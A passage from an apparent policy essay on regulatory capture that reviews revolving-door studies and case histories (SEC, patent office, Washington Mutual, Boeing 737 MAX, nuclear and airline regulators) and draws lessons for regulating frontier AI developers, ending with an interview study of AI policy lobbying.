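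The comparison allows for lasting differences between agencies and for changes from year to year. But presidents choose most agency heads, and a president who wants a crackdown may pick an experienced outsider to lead it. Large cases can also take years, so some of the penalties may come from investigations that a predecessor began. A few very large settlements could also account for much of the difference in total penalties.

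Strictness does not prove that these officials were serving the public. Duchin and Wang found that agencies under heads with private-sector experience were also more likely to write complicated rules. Officials who understand complicated rules can sell that knowledge when they leave, which gives them a reason to add complexity. This would be a different failure from the leniency that capture theorists usually expect, but it could still help incumbents by raising the fixed costs of compliance.

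### Why the findings differ

*Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) describes the research on whether departures weaken SEC enforcement as inconclusive. Studies may disagree partly because they examine people of different ranks. A staff lawyer can drop a case that few outsiders have heard of, while the head of an agency has a public record that future employers can inspect. The head therefore has more to gain from looking effective and less chance of hiding a favour.

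The results also depend on the measure used. A count of cases leaves out those that officials decided not to open, and a regulator can collect a large total in fines while treating a particular company leniently. An official could even act on both motives, by winning a famous case against one bank while being lenient with another that she hopes to join.

The jobs regulators take after leaving government also depend on their agency. A former SEC lawyer can join a law firm that values her experience of bringing cases, but an insurance commissioner may have fewer options outside the companies he supervised. In *Leave the Door Open?*, Eckstein, Granov and Shillo examined the careers of 6,430 directors and executives at large American companies. They found that the revolving door varied with people's former agency, their rank there, the job they took and how long they waited before taking it,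 and they argue that restrictions should vary too.

### Loyalty to a former employer

An official who comes from industry may be biased even if she never plans to return. Kubic, Silva and Toynbee (2026) studied this at the SEC office that reviews companies' financial statements, using 14 years of employment records for more than 250 of its accountants. They looked at indirect ties, as when a reviewer who used to work for Deloitte checks a company that Deloitte audits. Teams that included a reviewer with such a tie caught 16 to 19 per cent of errors, compared with 32 per cent for teams without one, according to the McCombs School of Business's *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight*. Reviewers with ties also asked fewer questions and pressed less often for corrections.

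One of the researchers explains in the McCombs School of Business's *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* that the bias appeared even when reviewers had no financial incentive and no continuing relationship with the auditor. Toynbee suspects the bias is unconscious. It resembles the epistemic capture that Sunstein described, in which officials sincerely share an industry's view. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, it would count as capture only if the accounting firms had intended it and acted to bring it about.

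The bias was strongest in a reviewer's first three to five years at the SEC and then faded. This may be because reviewers gradually came to think more like regulators, or because those most attached to their old firms left early. A reviewer had only a 3 per cent chance of being assigned a company her former employer had audited in her first year at the SEC, which suggests that the agency knows about the problem, but the chance rose to 25 per cent by her second year.

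A longer waiting period would cover more of the years in which the bias is strongest, but Toynbee notes that it might be hard to arrange with limited staff. This would be even harder for an AI regulator that had recruited most of its experts from three or four developers. If it kept each expert away from their former employer's models for five years, it would have to rely on them to judge the models of their former rivals.

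## Statistical studies of technology regulators

US patent office records let researchers match an official's decisions to the company that later hired her, which is seldom possible in studies of bank and securities regulators. Tabakovic and Wollmann used these records to follow more than a million decisions in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), and revised their results in 2024.

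### Patent examiners and their future employers

A patent examiner decides whether an invention deserves a patent and how much the patent should cover. A supervisor must review the decision, but Tabakovic and Wollmann call this review mostly a "rubber stamp". Most inventors pay a law firm to write the application and argue with the examiner, and these firms like to hire former examiners. The future employers in the study are therefore law firms rather than the companies that own the inventions. An examiner with two years' experience earns about $75,000 to $104,000, while a new patent attorney can earn as much as $160,000.

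Examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 per cent more patents to firms that later hired them, a difference of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points in the approval rate. The lowest estimate comes from an equation of this form:

chance of approval = examiner's usual generosity + firm's usual success + effect of the year + β × (1 if the firm later hires this examiner, otherwise 0)

Suppose an examiner approves 70 per cent of all her applications, and one firm does 5 points better than average with other examiners. She should then approve about 75 per cent of that firm's applications. If she approves 83 per cent and later goes to work there, β measures the other 8 points, which neither her generosity nor the firm's general quality explains. She also cannot have picked the firm's easiest cases, because the office assigns applications within each specialised unit more or less at random.

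But the examiner may have received several good applications from the firm, come to respect it, and then applied for a job there, which would be familiarity rather than capture. To distinguish familiarity from capture, Tabakovic and Wollmann looked at firms that never hired the examiner but had offices near the one that did. An examiner who hopes to work in Chicago cannot know which Chicago firm will have a vacancy, so she has a reason to please several of them.

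| | Firm that later hired the examiner | Other firms in the same postal code | Other firms elsewhere in the same city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra approvals, in percentage points | 8.5 | 5.0 | 2.3 |
| Citations of the patents granted | 21–27% fewer | 6–8% fewer | 6–11% fewer |

Tabakovic and Wollmann also looked at where patent examiners had gone to college. Those who left the office tended to find work near their old college, and while they were still examiners, they had approved more applications from law firms in that area. Respect for one firm would not explain leniency towards other firms nearby. The quality of the applications cannot have created the preference for the area either, because the examiners chose their colleges before they read any applications. Examiners who stayed at the office did not favour firms near their old colleges, which is evidence against ordinary local loyalty,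 although those who left may simply have been more attached to the area.

The extra approvals for future employers averaged 7.4 points in years when private employment grew weakly and 16 points when it grew strongly. This difference also suggests that examiners are influenced by their chance of being hired, since respect for a firm or affection for a home town should not vary with the job market. Tabakovic and Wollmann wrote in a 2018 summary for VoxEU, *Revolving doors and regulatory capture*, that the leniency disappeared in downturns, but their revised figures show that it only shrank.

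The table's second row is also evidence against the familiarity explanation. Patents granted to future employers received about a quarter fewer citations than others. Later patents cite important inventions more often, so citations are a rough measure of quality. If knowing a firm had helped examiners to recognise its good inventions, the patents they granted it should have been cited at least as often as others. Patents granted to future employers were also broader. Examiners usually make applicants add about 65 words of limiting language to their broadest claim, but they required 11 to 14 fewer words from future employers.

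Yet patents granted by examiners who later left for law firms received 6 to 9 per cent more citations overall than those granted by their colleagues. An examiner may therefore do better work than her colleagues in general, as the skill-building explanation of the revolving door predicts, and still be lenient towards firms she hopes will hire her.

Tabakovic and Wollmann count any special treatment that results from an official's wish for a job as capture. Carpenter and Moss would also want evidence that the law firms intended this. Some of the firms advertise their former patent examiners, but this shows only that they value the experience. Tabakovic and Wollmann doubt that explicit deals are common, since examiners who plan to apply to a firm already have a reason to avoid annoying it. They don't recommend banning examiners from moving to these firms, because a ban might discourage talented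 people from joining the patent office.

### Genetically modified crops

A company that wants to grow a genetically modified crop in the United States first needs the Department of Agriculture's permission to plant it in field trials. In *Caught in the Revolving Door*, Katic and Kim (2023) found that companies got this permission faster just before one of the department's officials left to become their in-house lobbyist, but not after the official had joined them.

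This timing is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies hired officials for their expertise, which should have helped after the move. It fits capture better, because an official can do favours only while in office. But the effect may be small, and the evidence for it comes from few people. An earlier version of the study, in Katic (2015), *Antecedents and Consequences of the Revolving Door between U.S. Regulatory Agencies*, covers 4,603 applications, of which Monsanto submitted 78 per cent. Of 252 senior officials, only four went on to work for one of the crop companies. While a company's future employee was in office, its applications took about 7 days less, and the average wait was 35 days.

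The 2015 result also depends on a statistical adjustment, without which the link between a future job and faster approval was not statistically significant. Companies that had waited longest in the past were more likely to hire officials, perhaps because they needed help, so Katic estimated how likely each company was to form such a tie and adjusted for it.

Most of the officials with ties to the industry held senior posts outside the branch that reviewed the crops, so any favours would probably have gone through colleagues. Faster decisions were also not necessarily worse. The department eventually approved about 96 per cent of the applications, and the study did not measure whether any of the trials caused harm.

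### Former officials and government contracts

The state can also favour a company by buying from it. Emery and Faccio (2025), in *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, traced the careers of 420,153 people in top positions at 12,869 American companies between 2000 and 2018. They compared these careers with contracts from 187 federal agencies. In an average year, about half of the companies had at least one former official in a top position.

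A company's chance of winning a contract from an agency rose by about 82 per cent in the year after it hired someone who had recently left that agency. The absolute increase was small, because the average chance for any one company and agency was under 3 per cent a year. Companies saw no such increase after hiring people who had left government more than two years earlier.

If companies hired officials to reward past favours, they should have won more contracts before the hires. This happened in the case of Darleen Druyun, a senior US Air Force official who went to prison after inflating the price of an aircraft deal with Boeing, her future employer. Emery and Faccio found 75 per cent more contracting in the year before a hire, but the increase shrank and lost statistical significance when they compared the companies with similar ones. They also found no increase before companies hired presidential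 appointees who left just after an election, although these officials had the power to do favours and a reason to look for work. However, that estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large effect.

Emery and Faccio conclude that companies mainly hire former officials for their knowledge, but they count personal connections as knowledge along with expertise. Both would be fresh in someone who had just left an agency, so the timing cannot show whether a company won a contract because its new executive understood the rules or because she knew people at the agency. Companies may also hire former officials when they already expect to do more business with an agency.

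Companies renegotiated 0.86 per cent of their government contracts to a higher price when they had no recent official from the agency, and 2.1 per cent when they had one. The average increase also grew, from 188 to 238 per cent of the original price. The extra renegotiation was concentrated in fixed-price contracts, which agencies usually use for simpler work. This suggests that the difference did not arise because companies hire former officials to manage complicated projects with unpredictable costs, since agencies usually pay for those by covering the supplier's costs and adding a fee. A former official might know how low a company can bid and which later changes the agency will accept.

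Emery and Faccio estimate the total extra cost over the period at $27.5 billion. The figure is rough because they multiplied an average percentage increase by the value of all the contracts, although larger contracts tended to have smaller percentage increases. Still, it shows why expertise is not an entirely reassuring explanation, since what an official learned at public expense can help a company charge the public more.

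### How rules can help incumbents without capture

In May 2018, the European Union began to enforce its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which limits what companies may do with personal data. Websites depend on outside suppliers to place advertisements, play videos and count visitors, and many of these suppliers collect data about the visitors. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, recorded which suppliers more than 27,000 websites used before and after enforcement began.

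Within a week, websites had cut their links to suppliers by 15 per cent, and concentration in the suppliers' market had risen by 17 per cent. A large supplier can lose business and still gain market share. Suppose one supplier has 60 of 100 links and small suppliers have the other 40. If websites drop 3 of the large supplier's links and 12 of the small suppliers' links, the large supplier's share rises from 60 to 67 per cent.

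Google and Facebook gained the most share. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites preferred large suppliers because they had better products or seemed less likely to break the law. Small suppliers lost customers in this case, though the fixed cost of compliance can also drive small companies out of business. Google and Facebook did not need favourable treatment from officials to gain share, and the French data regulator later fined both companies over their use of cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise visitors.

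The effect was mostly temporary. By the end of 2018, concentration had returned to its old level, except among advertising suppliers, where it was still 6.3 per cent higher. Regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until late 2020, so websites may have stopped worrying about enforcement. Websites had also been using more suppliers for years, and Johnson and colleagues had no clean comparison group of unaffected websites, so they could not say how much of the recovery would have happened anyway. The initial drop in supplier use is easier to attribute to the law, because three-quarters of it came within two days of the deadline.

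Carpenter argued against Stigler that incumbents can also gain from an honest regulator that simply knows them better. In *Protection without Capture*, Carpenter (2004) modelled drug approval as an optimal stopping problem, in which the regulator learns more about a product by waiting and has to choose the best moment to approve it.

A simplified example shows why familiarity matters. Let v be a drug's net benefit to the public, which the regulator does not yet know, and let d be the cost of a delay that would reveal it. If the regulator waits, it can reject a harmful drug, so the worst outcome is zero. An honest regulator should wait if

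E[max(v, 0)] − d > E[v]

where E means the average over the possibilities. Suppose d is $10 million. The regulator knows an established company well, and expects its drug to be worth either $30 million or $10 million with equal probability. The average is $20 million, and waiting would reduce it to $10 million, so the regulator approves the drug at once. A newcomer's drug has the same average but is less predictable, worth either $100 million or minus $60 million. Waiting is now worth half of $100 million, less the $10 million cost of delay. This comes to $40 million, so the regulator keeps testing.

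Carpenter's model also includes political pressure and assumes that some groups of consumers are better organised than others. In the example, if pressure from patients made a delay cost $35 million, waiting to approve the newcomer's drug would be worth only $15 million, so the regulator would approve it immediately.

Timing can help researchers distinguish this kind of favouritism from capture. Familiarity should not matter more just before an official changes jobs, as in the crop study, or when law firms are hiring. It should also matter less as a newcomer builds a record.

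### What carries over to frontier AI

A patent office makes hundreds of times more decisions than an AI regulator would. A researcher would need roughly 500 decisions about future employers and 500 about other companies to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of 8.5 percentage points in approval rates. A regulator that judged 40 frontier models a year would take 25 years to make that many decisions. Finding no sign that AI officials favoured their future employers would therefore be almost no evidence that they didn't. The crop study shows how much can depend on a handful of officials and one dominant company.

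Favoritism toward possible future employers is harder to detect when there are few of them. Tabakovic and Wollmann could compare firms a patent examiner might join with hundreds that she probably would not. An official who tests AI models might be lenient with every frontier developer to keep her job options open, which would leave no comparison group. If she were more lenient than her colleagues, she might just be more generous by temperament. Examiners who later joined law firms had approval rates about 4.5 percentage points higher for firms in general, and Tabakovic and Wollmann were reluctant to treat even this as evidence of capture.

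Frontier AI companies can outbid a government for staff by much more than patent law firms can, which increases testers' temptation to please them. The patent results also suggest that leniency grows when employers are hiring, as AI companies have been. But a company desperate for skilled people may hire a good tester even if she has been hard on its models, which gives her less reason to be lenient. We can't tell from the patent results which effect would be stronger in AI.

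Patent examiners also work largely alone, on cases that few outsiders notice, but several officials would probably share a decision to release a frontier model, and journalists and rival companies would be watching. A favour would be easier to hide in the work before the decision. A tester could stop looking for dangerous behaviour a few days early, or describe a worrying result in mild language. If the regulator delegated tests to the developer's own staff, as American aviation officials have done with aircraft certification, the testers would already depend on the company for their pay.

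To detect such favours, a government would have to keep records of who tested each model, what they reported and where they later worked. Tabakovic and Wollmann could link examiners to employers because the patent office publishes a list of everyone licensed to represent inventors. Data on executives would be a poor substitute because they would not include a government tester who joined an AI company as an ordinary researcher. Emery and Faccio's data have this limitation, as does Eckstein and colleagues' survey of large American companies, summarised on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, which found that 7.7 per cent of directors and executives had worked in government.

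The two ways incumbents gain without capture are easier to apply to AI, because they don't depend on officials' careers. For example, if a law made hospitals responsible for harm done by the AI models they use, hospitals might prefer the largest developers for the same reasons websites preferred Google. The GDPR results suggest that this preference could fade if nobody enforced the law.

Banning officials from joining AI companies would not fix either problem. The government could help newcomers more by testing their early models, so that officials knew something about these developers before they applied to release a powerful model. It could also publish clear standards that small developers could show customers they had met.

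## Case histories from aviation, banking and nuclear power

Internal emails and interviews with the people involved can help investigators work out what officials knew when they made a decision, which a count of decisions can't show. Historians can do much the same once archives open. Their work on four American regulators includes examples of companies influencing officials and of officials protecting themselves, as well as a reform that is hard to explain by company influence or self-protection.

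### Washington Mutual and its supervisor

Congress created the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) in 1989 to charter and regulate thrifts, which are banks that must hold most of their assets in mortgage lending. The largest thrift, Washington Mutual, had more than $188 billion in insured deposits when it collapsed in 2008, the biggest bank failure in American history. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011) that OTS had identified serious problems at the bank year after year but had not made it correct them.

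OTS had two financial reasons to keep the bank happy. It was funded by fees from the thrifts it supervised, and Washington Mutual supplied as much as 15 per cent of this income. The bank could also take its fees to a different federal supervisor by converting to a national bank. Countrywide had made the opposite switch, from national bank to thrift, in 2007.

These incentives were weaker than they look, because a failed bank pays no fees either. If strict enforcement would have raised the chance of Washington Mutual leaving OTS by 20 percentage points, the expected loss to OTS would have been 3 per cent of its income. Leniency would have led to a larger expected loss if it raised the chance of the bank failing by more than 20 points. An official who cared only about fees would therefore be lenient only if she thought failure was unlikely or too distant to affect her.

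OTS knew that the bank sold mortgages on which borrowers could pay so little each month that their debt grew, and that the bank used unrealistically low payments to judge whether borrowers could afford these loans. Lack of information therefore explains little of OTS's failure to act. The bank promised to fix the problems that examiners raised but did not. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, OTS took no enforcement action to ensure the fixes until the bank began losing billions of dollars. Before then, OTS had treated the bank's short-term profits as a reason not to act.

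OTS also kept information from the FDIC, which insured the deposits. It blocked the FDIC's access to bank data, refused to let it take part in examinations and rejected its requests to review loan files. Laffont and Tirole's theory describes a similar case, in which an agency protects a firm by hiding what it knows from Congress. Senator Carl Levin, who chaired the subcommittee, said the head of OTS had called the bank his "biggest constituent" (InvestmentNews, *Chummy OTS blew it on WaMu*, 2010).

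The Regulatory Review, in *Report on Financial Crisis Singles Out the Office of Thrift Supervision*, calls this regulatory capture because OTS had long promoted the interests of the companies it regulated. Carpenter and Moss would also want evidence that the industry had caused OTS to do this. None of the subcommittee's nine main findings, which concern the regulators' conduct, describes an effort by Washington Mutual to influence OTS. The bank may not have needed to try, since OTS had its own reasons to protect a large client. The case therefore fits the theory of self-serving officials at least as well as it fits capture.

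Rising house prices are a rival explanation for the leniency, because they made risky mortgages look safe to almost everyone. Federal bank regulators in general issued guidance on these loans instead of enforceable rules. Even the FDIC, which had a strong interest in preventing the failure, took no enforcement action of its own when facing opposition from other regulators. A shared mistake about house prices could account for much of the leniency, but it doesn't explain well why the OTS kept the FDIC away from the loan files. If OTS officials were trying to protect their agency, they failed, because Congress voted in 2010 to abolish it.

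An AI regulator funded by fees would have even fewer clients. If four developers paid equal amounts, each would supply a quarter of its income. The government could fund the regulator from taxes instead, or at least stop developers from choosing who supervises them. Ball's competing private regulators would have to overcome the same problem.

### The 737 MAX and delegated certification

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of every new American airliner, and for more than 50 years it has delegated part of this work. It used to appoint individual engineers, some of them employed by the manufacturer, who dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Under a programme fully introduced in 2009, Boeing itself chose and managed the employees who acted for the FAA. The FAA office that oversaw these roughly 1,500 employees had 42 to 45 staff, only about half of them engineers.

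Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing 346 people. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) was written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after an 18-month investigation. It blames the crashes on Boeing's technical mistakes and secrecy, and on weak FAA oversight that it calls the "pernicious result of regulatory capture".

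Both crashes involved MCAS, software that Boeing added because the plane's larger engines made it less stable in some conditions. MCAS could push the nose down without a command from the pilots, and it relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the plane and the oncoming air. On both flights the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS kept pushing the nose down until the pilots could not recover.

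The FAA missed the danger partly because Boeing told it so little. In 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an older system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". One of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA also agreed. Boeing knew too that one of its pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator test, a delay the pilot found catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds. Several of the FAA's representatives at Boeing knew about the test but did not report it, because no rule required them to.

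In March 2016 Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power over the plane at low speeds. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. Some of the agency's test pilots learned of it that year but did not tell the other offices. The FAA was also increasing the share of certification tasks it delegated to Boeing, from 28 of 87 in 2013 to 79 of 91 by November 2016.

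Other official reviewers emphasised complexity and lack of expertise more than capture. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the Joint Authorities Technical Review's report by experts from NASA and ten aviation authorities, points to outdated guidance, poor communication and a process that checked each change to the plane without examining how the changes worked together. PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) summarised the panel as finding that the FAA lacked the expertise to understand MCAS. The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in 2021 that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

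The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020) was milder still. The committee, which the transportation secretary had appointed, concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the certification process and that the process was effective. The experts it consulted thought that certifying the MAX as an entirely new aircraft would not have made it safer. But the committee described its approach as "collaborative, not investigatory", so it was unlikely to uncover improper influence. The inspector general agreed that Boeing and the FAA had followed the process, but found that the process did not ensure that Boeing employees who acted for the FAA were independent enough.

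The two explanations make different predictions about decisions where the FAA's specialists understood the danger, because ignorance can't explain why the agency would overrule them. The House committee's staff documented such decisions, as well as ones where the specialists didn't understand the danger.

| Decision | What the FAA's specialists knew | Role in the MAX crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Allowing MCAS to rely on one sensor | They did not fully understand the system | Central |
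| Removing MCAS from the pilots' manual | The officials who agreed did not know about the redesign | Left pilots unaware of the system |
| Approving the MAX's rudder cable | Many objected that debris from a broken engine could cut it; senior managers overruled them | None |
| Approving the 787's lithium batteries without a steel container | One engineer had proposed a container; managers left the choice to Boeing's delegated staff | None, but battery fires grounded the 787 in 2013 |

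The best evidence that FAA managers favoured Boeing concerns decisions that did not cause the crashes. Boeing's secrecy and the FAA's shortage of staff are enough to explain most of what went wrong with MCAS. Overruling experts does not prove capture either, because managers sometimes have good reasons to reject specialists' advice. In the battery case, though, the FAA required a steel container after the fires.

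The industry may still have contributed to the FAA's ignorance by pressing it to delegate more. In 2012 a committee chaired jointly by an FAA manager and a Boeing employee made recommendations that led the agency to expand its delegation programme. Unions for the agency's engineers and inspectors warned that it already had too few people to watch the companies' representatives. This would be corrosive capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense if the industry had meant to weaken oversight. But the industry could also have believed that delegation was more efficient, as aviation authorities around the world delegate work because manufacturers know their own products best.

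Boeing's representatives had a conflict of interest because Boeing paid and supervised them. In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of respondents perceived "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. A former Boeing engineer told the *Seattle Times* that under the older system "we knew we'd lose our livelihood" if they did not decide as the FAA would.

After the crashes, the FAA stopped Boeing from issuing the certificates that declare each finished MAX safe to fly. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued them in alternate weeks. The FAA (2026) found comparable production quality in both sets of weeks and returned the job fully to Boeing in July 2026. Like the rotation of bank examiners, alternating weeks is a sensible way to compare two inspectors of the same product. But Boeing knew about the comparison, and might be less careful when no comparison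 is under way. The comparison also covered production quality, whereas the fault in MCAS was in the design.

### The Atomic Energy Commission and its successor

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gave one agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), three jobs: continuing to make nuclear weapons, encouraging private companies to build reactors, and protecting the public from radiation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later took over the safety work, explains in its *History* that the AEC tried to protect the public without "imposing excessive requirements that would inhibit the growth of the industry".

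Reactor companies did not have to win over their regulator, because its own success depended on reactors being built. Congress offered little resistance either. *Controlling the atom*, a history of the years up to 1962, lists the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy among the groups that significantly shaped regulation. Many of the committee's members were enthusiastic about nuclear power, which fits Miller and Moe's model of a legislative committee that wants more of a service than the average legislator does.

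In 1956, the Atomic Energy Commission's safety advisers doubted that there was enough information to show that an experimental reactor planned near Detroit could operate safely. The commission let construction begin anyway. Trade unions challenged the permit, but the Supreme Court upheld it in 1961, partly because the company would still have to prove the reactor safe before running it. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, although nobody was hurt. The commission may have been making a reasonable bet that the problems could be solved during construction, but its duty to promote reactors gave it an extra reason to let construction begin.

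Critics argued that no agency should both promote and regulate an industry, and Congress eventually agreed. On 11 October 1974, President Gerald Ford signed the law that broke up the Atomic Energy Commission (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over civilian safety, and another agency received the weapons and research programmes.

The split did not change attitudes at once. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny found evidence that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC. Many of the NRC's staff had come from the old agency and may have brought its habits with them, even though they no longer had a duty to promote reactors.

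The usual complaint about the NRC is now the opposite, that it is too cautious. In an executive order of May 2025, President Donald Trump accused it of trying to protect Americans from the most remote risks while ignoring the benefits of nuclear power. According to the order, only two of the reactors approved for construction since 1978 had entered commercial operation. Fear of blame would explain such caution. Suppose an official at the old commission lost 10 points of reputation for delaying a reactor and 100 for approving one that had an accident. She would approve a reactor if the risk of an accident was no more than 10 per cent. If the split cut the penalty for delay to 1 point, because promoting reactors was now another agency's job, she would accept a risk of only 1 per cent.

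The small number of new reactors is weak evidence of how cautious the NRC was. Utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors by the late 1970s, because electricity demand was growing more slowly and reactors were becoming more expensive. That left the NRC with few plants to approve. Its requirements may also have raised costs and discouraged applications, so the effects of regulation are hard to separate from those of the market. The two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia finished years late and far over budget, even though the NRC had approved them in 2012.

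The executive order also said that the NRC's practice of charging applicants by the hour rewards slow reviews. Fees had given OTS a reason to be lenient, so how a regulator charges may matter as much as whether it charges. However, Congress sets the NRC's budget and the fees mainly repay the Treasury, so a longer review does not directly give the agency more money. Separating safety from promotion would remove one source of bias in an AI regulator, but its officials would still need some reason to care about the benefits of the models they delayed.

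### The Civil Aeronautics Board and airline deregulation

The Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between American states, on which routes and at what fares. Congress created the board in 1938 to bring order to a young industry because it thought excessive competition might ruin the airlines. The board's refusal to admit new trunk airlines was one of Stigler's examples. Between 1950 and 1974 the board received 79 applications from companies wanting to offer scheduled domestic flights and granted none.

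Fares on flights within one state, which the Board did not control, show what this cost passengers. In the mid-1970s, a flight between Los Angeles and San Francisco cost less than half as much as one between Boston and Washington, although the distances were similar. Traffic and weather explain some of the difference, but California's airlines also filled more of their seats. Airlines under the Board could not compete on price, so they competed by offering more flights and better meals, which used up much of their potential profit.

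Until about 1975, this history fits Stigler's theory well. Then Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings that publicised the high fares, and President Ford backed reform. The Board's chairman, John Robson, began to loosen its rules and told Congress in 1976 that he supported deregulation. His successor, the economist Alfred Kahn, approved deep discounts, made it easier for airlines to enter new routes and campaigned for a law to remove the Board's main powers. Most large airlines opposed the law at first, although United supported it. President Jimmy Carter signed it in October 1978, and the Board closed at the end of 1984.

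The airlines lost their protection from newcomers, so an industry cannot always keep the regulation it has acquired, even when it has the advantage over scattered customers that Olson expected small groups to have. Peltzman's version of the theory explains the outcome better, because lower fares, like lower freight rates, had become politically valuable, and the airlines had less to defend once they had spent their gains on half-empty planes. But this explanation is easier to give in hindsight. In 1970, someone using the same reasoning could have predicted that the airlines would ask the Board to limit the number of flights.

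Budget maximization explains this case even less well. Niskanen's agency head would try to enlarge the Board, or at least find it new work, and would not help Congress close it. Someone could reply that Kahn, like Niskanen himself, was a "zealot" for efficiency, and that Carter appointed him for that reason. Kahn may also have gained personally, since Carter put him in charge of fighting inflation in 1978. Both replies still assume that officials respond to incentives, but they give up the claim that those incentives make officials want larger agencies.

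The case is still consistent with weaker versions of both theories. The Board protected existing airlines for almost forty years, and a correction that slow would come far too late for AI. Reform was also easier because Congress could abolish controls on fares and routes while leaving the FAA in charge of safety. An AI licensing agency might combine economic and safety regulation, and incumbents could then defend a barrier to entry as a safety rule.

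### The limits of case histories

Investigators usually study a regulator after something has gone wrong. Suppose that 100 regulators are funded by fees and another 100 by taxes, and that five in each group allow a disaster. The two groups fail equally often, but investigators who looked only at the five fee-funded failures would find that each regulator depended on its clients' money, and might well blame the fees. To discover that the failure rates were equal, they would also have to study the 190 regulators that had no disaster.

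The 737 MAX also offers unclear lessons about delegating certification to manufacturers. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94 per cent of the certification activities for their own aircraft, according to government figures cited by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Yet American airlines had only one passenger death from 2010 to 2018, with more than 10 million flights a year, so delegation was compatible with an excellent safety record. That record doesn't show that the newer form of delegation is safe, however, because many of the planes in service had been approved before 2009, and good pilots and air traffic control can compensate for weak certification.

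Investigators also know what went wrong. When they search 600,000 pages of records for warnings about MCAS, they will find the engineer who asked the right question. They have less reason to look for mistaken warnings about other systems. The officials who received all these warnings could not yet tell which were right, so a decision that looks like a favour to the company may have been an ordinary error of judgment.

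The people who write these histories have interests too. Members of Congress had passed a law in 2012 requiring the FAA to work with industry on certification, so when they later investigated the FAA, they had a reason to blame the agency and Boeing. The transportation secretary, whose department includes the FAA, appointed the committee that reached the mildest verdict. The NRC's history staff wrote *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2024* (Walker and Wellock, 2024). The findings on Washington Mutual are more persuasive in this respect because the subcommittee's Democratic chairman and its senior Republican, Tom Coburn, issued them together.

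Regulatory success is harder to study than failure because it usually leaves no accident to investigate. From 1960, Frances Kelsey of the US Food and Drug Administration refused to approve the sedative thalidomide, despite repeated pressure from the company that wanted to sell it. People know she was right because the drug injured thousands of children in countries that had allowed it. If every country had refused, she might have looked needlessly slow. A regulator that persuaded every developer to hold back a dangerous AI model would have no such comparison in its defence.

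## Interviews, documents and lobbying records on AI policy

Researchers have studied how AI companies influence governments by interviewing people who observe it and by reading news reports, hearing transcripts and comments sent to regulators. AI policy is too recent for the kind of inquiry that followed the collapse of Washington Mutual or the 737 MAX crashes.

### Seventeen interviews

Wei and colleagues carried out the first systematic study of regulatory capture in American AI policy. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews: two with congressional staffers (one current, one former), five with academics and other researchers, six with people at American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four with people at think tanks in the European Union and Britain. They did not contact anyone at companies that develop general-purpose AI.

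They showed each interviewee a table of ways in which an industry can influence policy, and asked which ones mattered most for AI. The finished list has 15, and these six came up most often:

| Channel of influence | Interviews (of 17) | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would lose an "AI arms race" with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners |
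| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university laboratories |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of training data |
| Status | 7 | Politicians who want to be close to "the cool tech CEO" |
| Media capture | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles |

These numbers count experts, who can see a company trying to influence officials without knowing whether it succeeded. For example, Wei and colleagues heard that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had joined Microsoft, which later became the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's AI forums. The aide may have arranged this, but the extra seat doesn't show that Microsoft changed any law. The interviews could also miss successful influence, since probably none of the interviewees would have heard about a single phone call that weakened a bill. Showing them a list of possible answers may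 also have prompted some of what they said.

There was also little policy to examine in early 2024, when no government in the United States, Britain or the European Union was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI. Most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured American policy, and Wei and colleagues warn against reading their results that way. The interviewees also disagreed about what the public interest was, naming 14 goals for regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal in more than seven. Carpenter and Moss want anyone who alleges capture to state the public interest first, which seems hard even for people who study AI policy.

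The study is more informative about what the experts expected companies to want. Most feared weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using policy against competitors, and two of those doubted it. One said that AI companies had not yet turned their products into a commercial success, so they were not trying to build barriers. That reason no longer holds, since by September 2026 Anthropic had made a profit for two quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares to the public, as Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. The other sceptic said that barriers don't matter "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". This still holds, since a rule that costs $20 million adds only 2 per cent to a $1 billion training run.

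A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies might want the law to require what they already do. They would avoid new costs, while their competitors would have to spend money to catch up.

### Capture in the news

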